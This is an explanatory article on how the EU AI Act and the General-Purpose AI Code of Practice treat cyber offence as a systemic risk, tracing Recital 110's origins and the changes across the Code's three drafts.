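# Cyber offence as a specified systemic risk in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

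## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models, and the code of practice

In the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence, cyber offence is the risk that an AI model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks. It is one of four "specified systemic risks" that developers of the most capable models must always assess once they have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025. The other three concern harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code spells out duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The most relevant provisions of the Act are Article 3 (definitions), Article 51 (classification), Article 55 (duties) and Article 56 (codes of practice).

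### Which models the rules cover

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool for screening job applicants, and regulates them according to what people use them for. A separate chapter deals with the models inside these systems. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a language model.

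The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model can be placed on the market before its public launch. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, this includes offering access through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service, as well as using the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties. Providers that offer a model in the EU have the same duties whether they are based in California or Paris, according to the Commission's questions and answers.

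The Act classes a small number of these models as general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...", so the threshold rises as those models improve. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission's criteria include evaluation results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

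Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51(2) adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetical steps on numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that threshold. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will be met. The notice can therefore be due before training ends.

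The provider may contest the presumption but has to show, from the model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation under powers that the Act grants) as algorithms and hardware improve.

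Both routes bring a model under the rules because it is generally advanced, not because it can hack well, and the risk of cyber-attacks is considered only afterwards. That order makes sense as long as hacking skill grows with general skill. It works less well for a smaller model trained intensively on security work, whose training stays below 10^25 operations. The presumption would not cover such a model, which would come under the rules only if an evaluation found its capabilities level with those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designated it.

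### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence with three parts, and a risk has to satisfy all three.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A danger that any basic chatbot poses to the same degree, such as help with wording a fraudulent email, would probably not qualify.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Cyber-attacks fall most obviously under public security. The effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for the first attack before it starts assessing the risk.

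Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer of the model, through the companies that build it into products, to the people who use them. If a model can write working attack code, that ability is in principle available in every product built on it.

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so both rare attacks that do severe harm and frequent attacks that do modest harm can qualify.

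The first of the three parts becomes awkward to apply over time, because high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, which keep changing. If a certain level of hacking skill is found only in the leading models this year but in much smaller ones the next, then on a literal reading the risk from that skill would stop being specific to high-impact capabilities just as it became more widespread. The Code largely settles the matter for its signatories by putting cyber offence on a fixed list.

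### The four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties under the Act, chiefly on documentation and copyright. Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full, adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it;
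- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them with possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and where appropriate to national authorities;
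- (d) ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page calls for the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with internal or independent external testing as appropriate, and for continuous assessment after that.

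Duty (b) is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63). The duty covers risks that stem from development, but the definition excludes models in research and development that have not reached the market. Duty (b) could be read as covering the development stage of models that later reach the market. It is much less clear how that reading would apply to a model that causes harm during testing and never reaches the market.

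Cyber offence is the risk that a model helps somebody attack other people's computer systems, and it falls under duties (a) and (b). Commitment 6 of the Code, which elaborates duty (d), instead concerns attacks on the provider. According to the security association ASIS, it requires security measures to protect the model from theft and from unauthorised access or release.

### What a code of practice is

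Article 55 does not name any particular risk, and only recital 110 mentions offensive cyber capabilities. The article also does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk a provider may accept. The Act leaves these matters to codes of practice and, later, to technical standards.

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes of practice. It may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry and academia may support the work. A code should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The topics listed in Article 56 include "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union ...", which is the legal basis for a list of named risks that includes cyber offence.

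Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of its working groups. They had input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the experts delivered the Code on 10 July. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have since confirmed that the Code is adequate.

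The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it contains all of the Code's material on cyber offence.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and its legal effect is modest. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Following one gives a company a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A code gives no such presumption, so the Commission may still find that a signatory has broken the Act, even if it has carried out every measure in the Code. According to the Commission,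 signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would if they demonstrated compliance in another way.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same four duties, but it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), which the Commission then assesses. The provider has to design its own method for deciding which systemic risks its model poses and persuade the Commission that the method is good enough. Given Recital 110, it probably could not leave out cyber offence, but the Code's detailed definition and procedures do not bind it.

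### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026. Six are large model developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other fifteen are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means.

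The list of signatories overstates how many companies the Safety and Security chapter affects in practice. Article 56(7) allows providers without a systemic-risk model to commit only to the obligations in Article 53, and the list does not show which ones have done so. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant to a "small number of providers".

Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the code. It had announced its refusal before Euronews published *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) on 1 August 2025, and it was still not on the list of signatories thirteen months later. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either. These companies have to take the alternative route for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

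### Dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, shortly before enforcement began. Its best-known change postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The regulation does not postpone any rules for general-purpose models or change Article 3(65), Article 51 or Article 55.

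The amending regulation changed Article 56(6). Under the earlier wording, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together, and the Commission could then approve it by an implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Commission now assesses codes, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", but can no longer formally approve them. Recital 41 of the amending regulation explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so they do not strictly need an implementing act. The Code's weak legal status, previously inferred from what Article 55(2) leaves out, is now explicit in EU legislation.

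Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the amendment removed the procedure for approval. The sensible reading is that a code counts as approved once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Recital 41 supports this reading, though for the safety duties it cites Article 54(2), apparently mistakenly, instead of Article 55(2).

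## What Recital 110 says about offensive cyber capabilities

Recital 110 is the only place where the AI Act mentions offensive cyber capabilities. Its three long sentences, in the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, cover the harms that general-purpose models could cause, the conditions that make those harms more likely, and the dangers that "international approaches" have identified so far, which include offensive cyber capabilities.

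### Harms, conditions and capabilities

Recital 110 gives an explicitly open-ended list of harms. It includes major accidents, "disruptions of critical sectors", serious consequences for public health and safety, negative effects on democratic processes and on "public and economic security", and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A cyber-attack that shut down a hospital network would disrupt a critical sector, and one that stopped bank payments would also affect economic security.

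Systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", according to the recital, and several other factors influence them. Four matter especially for cyber-attacks:

- **Autonomy.** A more autonomous model can carry an attack through more steps without human help.
- **Access to tools.** With a command line and a network connection, a model can act on other computers, where it could otherwise only describe what to do.
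- **Release strategy.** If the provider publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with enough hardware can run it outside the provider's control.
- **The potential to remove guardrails.** A refusal to write attack code offers little protection if users can train it away.

The recital's last sentence lists eight matters that need attention: misuse and loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; offensive cyber capabilities; interaction and tool use; self-replication; bias; disinformation and threats to privacy; and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". Its example of offensive cyber capabilities is "the ways in [which] vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled".

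The Act does not define any of these three activities. In ordinary security usage, vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Exploitation means turning the flaw into a working technique, such as one that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Operational use presumably means using the technique against a real target. Defenders also routinely look for flaws, and often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Because the recital joins the activities with "or", its wording covers a model that can find flaws but not exploit them.

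Other items on the list overlap with this one. The item on tool use includes the capacity to "interfere with critical infrastructure". A worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself between computers) could cause the kind of chain reaction that the last item describes.

### Where the wording comes from

The phrase about vulnerability discovery is older than the recital. It appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

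| | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the item | "Cyber capabilities" | "Offensive cyber capabilities" | "offensive cyber capabilities" |
| What the AI does | "aid" | "enable" | "can be enabled" |
| Activities | vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use | the same | the same |
| Reminder about defensive uses | yes | yes, in the same words | no |

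Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) dates the announcement to 21 July 2023. The cyber item was on a list of topics for red-teaming (adversarial testing) that applied only to generative models more powerful than any then on the market. In the same document, the US government promised to work with its allies on an international code of conduct.

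The G7, a group of seven large democracies whose work the EU also takes part in, produced such a code three months later. The European Commission's page on the code, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), dates it to 30 October. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the G7's digital ministers endorsed the wider framework containing the code on 1 December. The final negotiations on the AI Act began five days later.

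Small details show that the EU's drafters worked from the G7 text. The White House list has a comma between "design" and "acquisition" in its item on weapons, but the G7 code and the recital both omit it. The G7 code and the recital also share the chain-reaction item, with its odd phrase "an entire domain activity", which is not in the White House list. The recital's first item, on misuse and loss of control, is the only one with no counterpart in the G7 list. Its wording matches a line in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU, the United States, China and other governments signed at an AI safety summit in November 2023.

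Both earlier texts add that cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications", so a developer may have good reason to build them in. The recital leaves this out. The drafters may have been shortening the text, since they also dropped the G7's reference to "non-state actors" from the item on weapons. Because of the omission, companies that build models for defenders cannot cite Recital 110 as recognition that the same capabilities also protect people. They have to base that argument on the definition of systemic risk or on the G7 code itself.

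The change from "aid" to "enable" could also matter. A model aids an attacker if it saves an hour of work, but "enable" suggests that the attacker could not have done the task without it. If so, the recital is narrower than the White House text, although one verb in an explanatory paragraph is weak support for a legal argument.

### How the passage entered the Act

In its original proposal of April 2021, the Commission said little about models. It only expected companies that supplied models to cooperate with the makers of finished AI systems (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*).

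The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. It added Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems but tied the new rules to high-risk uses. According to Kutterer, a provider could avoid these rules by excluding such uses in its terms. Hacking did not clearly fit this approach because it is a form of misuse, not a regulated line of business such as recruitment.

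The European Parliament went further in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Its Article 28b would have placed duties on providers of "foundation models", the term then in use for large general-purpose models. Under the version that two parliamentary committees had approved, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The list does not name cyber-attacks, though they could have come under safety. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* describes cybersecurity as a quality that the models themselves should have, alongside performance and predictability.

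Both positions predate the White House commitments, so neither institution could have taken the phrase from them. The Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated through the autumn without agreeing on general-purpose models.

By 28 November 2023, a compromise was emerging. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to member states' representatives, contains a draft definition of systemic risk that refers to "serious negative impact on products, capital and services and the society as a whole", but no recital listing examples of such risks.

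The passage appears in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which seems to be the earliest public draft that contains it. The file name dates the draft to 6 December, the day the last round of talks opened. The cyber item is already identical to the final one, including the missing "which", and the reminder about defensive uses is already gone. The drafters therefore probably inserted the passage in the week or so between the two documents. They had little time to debate it afterwards because, according to Agence Europe, the negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours of the talks.

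In January 2024 officials revised the recitals to match the agreed articles. The passage is Recital 60m in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which contains the compromise text of 26 January. The officials had removed a reference to "otherwise harmful content" from the list of harms but did not change the cyber item. Later, "devote attention", a phrase from the G7 code, became "pay attention", and the model's "degree of autonomy" became its "level of autonomy". Lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws before publication, probably made these two small changes.

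None of these drafts shows negotiation over the cyber item in particular. It came into the Act as part of a borrowed list, which is a reason not to put too much weight on its exact wording.

### What a recital can and cannot do

Recitals explain a law, but the rules themselves are in its articles. In *Nilsson & Ors* (Case C-162/97, 1998), a standard authority on the difference, the European Court of Justice held that a law's preamble, meaning its recitals, "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it "as a ground for derogating from the actual provisions" of the law. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court added that a preamble cannot justify an interpretation clearly contrary to a provision's wording.

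However, when a provision's wording allows more than one reading, the Court does use recitals to choose between them. In *Fellinger*, it had to decide how a social-security regulation applied to unemployment benefit for a frontier worker, who had worked in one country and lived in another. It relied partly on the preamble, which gave the mobility of labour as an aim.

The Commission cannot fine a provider for ignoring Recital 110. It would have to show that the provider breached an article, most likely the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. Because that article does not list specific risks, the Commission could use the recital to support its view that systemic risks include cyber-attacks. But the recital cannot broaden the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

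The recital's wording also limits its weight. It says that models "could" pose systemic risks, and the sentence that mentions offensive cyber capabilities reports what international approaches have identified. The EU legislature does not itself find there that hacking ability is a systemic risk.

The passage has had more practical influence through codes of practice. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it facilitates a code. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* already contained this requirement. Another recital in the Council of the European Union's January text calls for codes to help establish "a risk taxonomy of the type and nature of the systemic risks". Recital 110 already lists risks that such a taxonomy could include. A voluntary code could then turn the mention of cyber capabilities into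 specific commitments for the companies that sign, which the recital could not do.

### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Recital 110 describes something a model can do, while Article 3(65) defines a risk, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. This difference probably comes from the White House list. Testers can measure in a laboratory whether a model finds a flaw in a program, but not whether a hospital will lose its computers as a result.

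One way to connect the two is to treat the capability as a source of risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which offers draft text for AI safety standards and codes of practice, distinguishes risks from risk sources. It notes that some definitions treat risks as possible unwanted events and risk sources as their underlying causes. In those terms, the hospital's loss of its computers is the risk, and the model's ability to write attack code is one of its sources. The distinction fits Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources".

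Suppose that a model finds 100 previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The provider offers the model only to the software's maintainers, who fix the flaws before anyone else learns of them. The model has the first ability named in the recital, vulnerability discovery. Yet attackers now have 100 fewer flaws to exploit, and it is hard to identify a negative effect on public security, let alone a significant one. If older, smaller models could have found the same flaws, the risk would also not be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

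Now suppose that the provider of an equally good flaw-finder sells access to anyone. This model is among the most advanced, writes working exploits for the flaws it finds, and can run them against other computers without supervision. Many hospitals and electricity companies use the flawed software and take months to install repairs. All three parts of the definition are probably met, although the model finds the same 100 flaws. A flaw-finding test would not measure the difference, which comes from the model's further capabilities and from several of the conditions in the recital, such as autonomy, access to tools and release strategy.

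A model's capability is useful evidence of its risk. Providers often cannot tell a defender from an attacker, since both may ask for the same analysis of the same program. They also cannot be sure that a restricted model will stay restricted. The definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and some misuse is foreseeable once a very capable model has many users.

The Act itself infers risk from capability when it decides which models to regulate. Recital 111, as reproduced in *Recital 111* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" and that a model with high-impact capabilities should count as presenting them. That inference concerns a model's general level of capability, however, and the provider can rebut it. A month after the political agreement, Kutterer listed "aligning systemic risks with highly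 capable models" among the challenges facing the new rules.

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers already under the rules to assess "possible" systemic risks, so the duty applies before anyone has established that such a risk exists. A provider whose model finds serious flaws therefore cannot skip the assessment on the ground that finding flaws is harmless in itself. It has to examine who could use the model, against what, and with which safeguards in place before concluding that the risk is absent or acceptable.

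## How the definition changed over three drafts

The thirteen experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final version. Cyber offence is the first systemic risk listed in each draft, but its description changed every time. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is dated 14 November. Its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March. The experts signed the drafts as chairs and vice-chairs and added notes explaining some of their reasons.

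All three descriptions begin with "Risks related to offensive cyber capabilities" and then diverge.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the list | first of six | first of five | first of four |
| Threshold | none | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | the same |
| Targets named | none | "critical systems (e.g. critical infrastructure)" | the same |
| Words before the activities | "such as" | "This includes, for example" | "This includes" |
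| Finding flaws | "vulnerability discovery" | "automated vulnerability discovery" | the same |
| Turning flaws into attacks | "exploitation" | "exploit generation" | the same |
| Attacking real targets | none | none | "operational use" |
| Attacking more targets | none | "attack scaling" | the same |

### November 2024: capabilities without a threshold

Work on the Code had begun only in October, and the chairs called the first draft "light in detail". Under its Measure 6, signatories would treat six risks as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The draft described cyber offence in one line: "Risks related to offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation."

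The line closely follows Recital 110 but leaves out operational use, the stage at which somebody attacks a real target. The drafters limited the items on manipulation and discrimination to large-scale cases but set no minimum scale of harm for the cyber item. Read literally, that item would have covered a model that finds a minor bug in a hobbyist's website.

A rule of interpretation made that reading unlikely. In cases of doubt, signatories were to read the list in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. Each provider had to work out for itself what that threshold meant for hacking.

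The drafters also put "Cyber-offensive capabilities" on a separate list of sources of risk, under the heading "Dangerous model capabilities", so hacking skill was both a risk and a cause of risk. This overlap could have caused trouble because Sub-Measure 9.3 required providers to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, including one that would be intolerable without safeguards. A provider could have defined that tier by how well its model hacks or by how much damage an attacker could do with the model. The two approaches would give very different results if the likely targets were well defended.

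The chairs put three open questions about the list to stakeholders:

- What criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic?
- Which risks should they add first?
- How should the list deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images?

They did not ask whether cyber offence belonged on the list or how to define it. A separate question was whether a standard or consensus on the tiers of severity was already forming.

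Stakeholders had two weeks to answer, until 28 November (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The survey form allowed 500 characters for each answer about the list. The chairs received 354 written submissions (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). They also polled participants in working group meetings and held workshops with model providers.

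### Objections to the first list

CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels-based group that works on human rights in technology policy, objected to the prominence of cyber offence. It argued that the list favoured severe but speculative harms over dangers people already face, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. For cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it saw "a lack of clear evidence" that current or imminent models posed a significant marginal risk, meaning a risk beyond what existing technology makes possible. It cited a survey of the research by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues and a US government report on models with published weights, both from 2024.

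It also raised the concern that providers would read the order of the list as a ranking and spend their limited safety budgets on the items at the top. It recommended that the drafters either put the best-evidenced risks first or make clear that the order was random. The drafters did neither in the two later lists, where cyber offence is still first.

The argument about evidence concerned the models of late 2024 and those expected soon after, so it needs to be reconsidered with each new generation. It also does not justify skipping an assessment, because a provider that finds no marginal risk can report that result. The worry about budgets is stronger, because a fixed list makes every signatory spend money on every item, even if its model is poor at hacking.

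The drafters never replied to CDT Europe by name, but a recital in the second draft invokes the precautionary principle, which allows protective action before the scientific evidence is complete. Under that recital, signatories would also extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. For hacking, this means considering where capabilities are heading as well as what models have already done.

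In *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, considered cyber offence and discrimination "more grounded in specific models of harm" than the other four items. But it questioned how either risk relates to model characteristics that a provider can measure, especially when the provider does not know how customers will use the model.

Hugging Face proposed sorting risks by how they arise. One category was abuse on a drastically larger scale, such as hackers sifting through terabytes of data for flaws and leaked secrets and exploiting them automatically. Another covered AI in critical settings, including global outages caused by faulty AI-written code. Either could shut down a hospital's computers, but only the first involves an attacker. The drafters kept to a definition built around attacks, so cyber offence never covered such outages.

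ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, proposed limiting the list to foreseeable risks "reasonably related to the intended use cases" of the AI. It did not mention cyber offence, but its proposal would have excluded most of it. No provider intends its model to be used for attacks on hospitals, but such misuse is foreseeable, which is enough under Article 3(65). The experts did the opposite in the third draft, requiring signatories to consider foreseeable misuse, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful".

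*Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), by ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of an association of computing professionals, contained twelve recommendations, none of them about cyber offence. One was to delete automated AI research from the list, on the grounds that faster AI development should not count as a harm. The next draft kept automated AI research only as an example under loss of human oversight. ACM Europe TPC later reported that this draft incorporated eight of its recommendations.

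Members of the European Parliament following the Act's implementation wanted a clearer methodology for the concept of systemic risk, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

### December 2024: large-scale, sophisticated attacks

The second draft defined cyber offence as risks from hacking capabilities "that could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. It gave three examples: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, and attack scaling".

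The main change was the addition of a harmful event to the description. The November version had named only model capabilities, and a provider could have tested for those without thinking about any victim. Now the provider had to consider whether its model's capabilities could lead to attacks of a certain kind.

Those attacks had to be both large-scale and sophisticated. The drafters defined neither adjective, but the wording seems to exclude a crude email scam sent to ten million people, as well as a patient break-in at one small company, even if it is sophisticated. The words "could enable" broaden the definition, because a provider would not have to wait for an attack or for evidence that somebody was planning one.

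The examples changed too. "Automated" suggests that the model searches for flaws largely by itself rather than answering a researcher's questions. "Exploit generation" is narrower than "exploitation" because it covers writing the attack code but not necessarily running it. "Attack scaling" was new and undefined, but presumably means that the same attackers can hit more targets at once. Operational use was still not listed, though "for example" meant that the list was not exhaustive.

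The chairs did not explain any of this in their note on the changes. They probably wanted to bring the item closer to the definition in Article 3(65).

The drafters did explain that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", although signatories should consider them when analysing risks. Cyber-offensive capabilities stayed on the list of risk sources, but the heading "Dangerous model capabilities" became "Model capabilities". The drafters added that a model with these capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk, and acknowledged, as they had earlier, that many of the capabilities also have beneficial uses. Companies that build models for defenders can cite these statements, whereas Recital 110 contains nothing they could cite for this purpose.

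In the second draft, the AI Office also raised the possibility of moving the list out of the Code. It noted in a box at the head of the section that all providers, including those who do not sign, must interpret systemic risk in the same way. It wrote that the criteria and the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. Guidelines would have given non-signatories an official statement that cyber offence is a systemic risk. The experts kept the list in the Code, so it applies only to signatories.

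### The selection criteria applied to cyber offence

In December the chairs published the criteria they had used to choose the five risks on their list, and encouraged signatories to use the same criteria to look for further risks. They did not show how each risk scored against the criteria, so any account of how they applied them to cyber offence is a reconstruction.

The first few criteria repeat Article 3(65), and the new threshold helps cyber offence meet them. Many models can assist with simple hacking, but large-scale, sophisticated attacks are more likely to need the most advanced models.

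Four more criteria concern the nature of the harm. They describe events like the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which a self-spreading malicious program locked the files on computers in about 150 countries within days, although that attack did not involve a general-purpose AI model.

The harm had *high velocity*, meaning it could outpace existing safeguards and decisions. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Attackers can study a patch to learn which flaw it fixes. A model that does this in hours would leave organisations even less time to install the patch.

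*Compounding or cascading* harm passes through several layers of systems or society. WannaCry disabled computers at English hospitals, which then had to cancel appointments, so a flaw in an operating system affected patients. Cyber offence fits this criterion well because thousands of organisations depend on the same few programs.

Cyber offence fits *irreversibility* less well, because only some of its harms are permanent. An organisation with good backups can restore locked files, and software makers can repair flaws. However, stolen medical records remain stolen, and nobody can undo a death that results from a delayed operation. A biological attack is a much clearer example of irreversible harm.

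*Asymmetric impact* means that a few people or events can have a large effect. Attack code is very easy to copy, so a small group can use the same exploit against many victims. Defenders benefit from easy copying too, because one patch can protect every user who installs it. Whether a capable model helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on who gets it first. The drafters listed this "offence-defence balance" separately, among the factors that influence a model's risk.

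The last three criteria are practical. *Coverage* means that major international frameworks recognise the risk. The chairs named the G7's Hiroshima code, the interim international scientific report on AI safety, a report by a United Nations advisory body and a paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Cyber offence easily meets this criterion because the Hiroshima code mentions offensive cyber capabilities. But the list in Recital 110 of the Act comes from the Hiroshima code, so the Act and the Hiroshima code are not independent judgements that the risk is serious.

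The risk must also be *assessable at the level of model providers*. A provider can test its model's hacking skills and restrict who uses it, but it knows much less about potential victims' defences. Hugging Face had raised a similar difficulty, and the drafters allowed for part of it, writing that in some cases a provider might be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

Finally, *established practice* requires existing work to have shown that at least some aspects of the risk can be assessed. Developers had already promised to test for cyber capabilities in the White House commitments of 2023. This criterion favours risks that large companies have chosen to study. Hugging Face had criticised that preference a week earlier, suspecting that the first list drew heavily on those companies' own safety frameworks because they would readily agree to work they were already doing.

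The practical criteria support cyber offence strongly, but they show that the risk is familiar and testable more than that it is grave.

The experts dropped the practical criteria from the third draft, saying that these might change over time and vary between signatories. They kept the four criteria on the nature of the harm, with small changes, but signatories would now use them only to choose risks beyond the fixed list. Every signatory therefore had to select cyber offence for assessment, and could no longer use the criteria to argue that the risk did not concern its model.

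### March 2025: from examples to a minimum

The third draft has the same threshold as the second. Its list of activities reads: "This includes automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling." The drafters added "operational use" and deleted "for example".

The March draft added "operational use", so the definition again covered all three activities from Recital 110. The addition matters most for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, because they can run an exploit as well as write it. Under the December draft, a provider had to infer that operational use was relevant.

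The deletion had a legal effect because of how the experts defined "including" in the draft's glossary. The word introduced a non-exhaustive set that signatories should treat as "the minimum required by the term referred to", and the glossary also applied to grammatical variations such as "includes". A signatory therefore had to cover all four activities and any others that were relevant.

A provider might test its model thoroughly on finding flaws and writing exploits, but never on running an attack against a simulated network. Under the December wording, it could say that it had assessed cyber offence through two of the examples, but under the March wording its assessment would lack a required part. Likewise, "including on critical systems" in the first sentence makes attacks on such systems part of the minimum.

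The drafters removed "for example" from the description of every risk that stayed on the list, which suggests that they were tightening the language generally and probably not singling out cyber offence. The final text of July 2025 reversed the change for cyber offence by putting "e.g." before the four activities.

The chairs' summary of changes contains little about the cyber item. It omits both the return of operational use and the removal of "for example". The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the list as a whole to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and had "refined and expanded" the descriptions. They changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found the old label clearer. They also explained that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, deal better with some of the risks they had removed.

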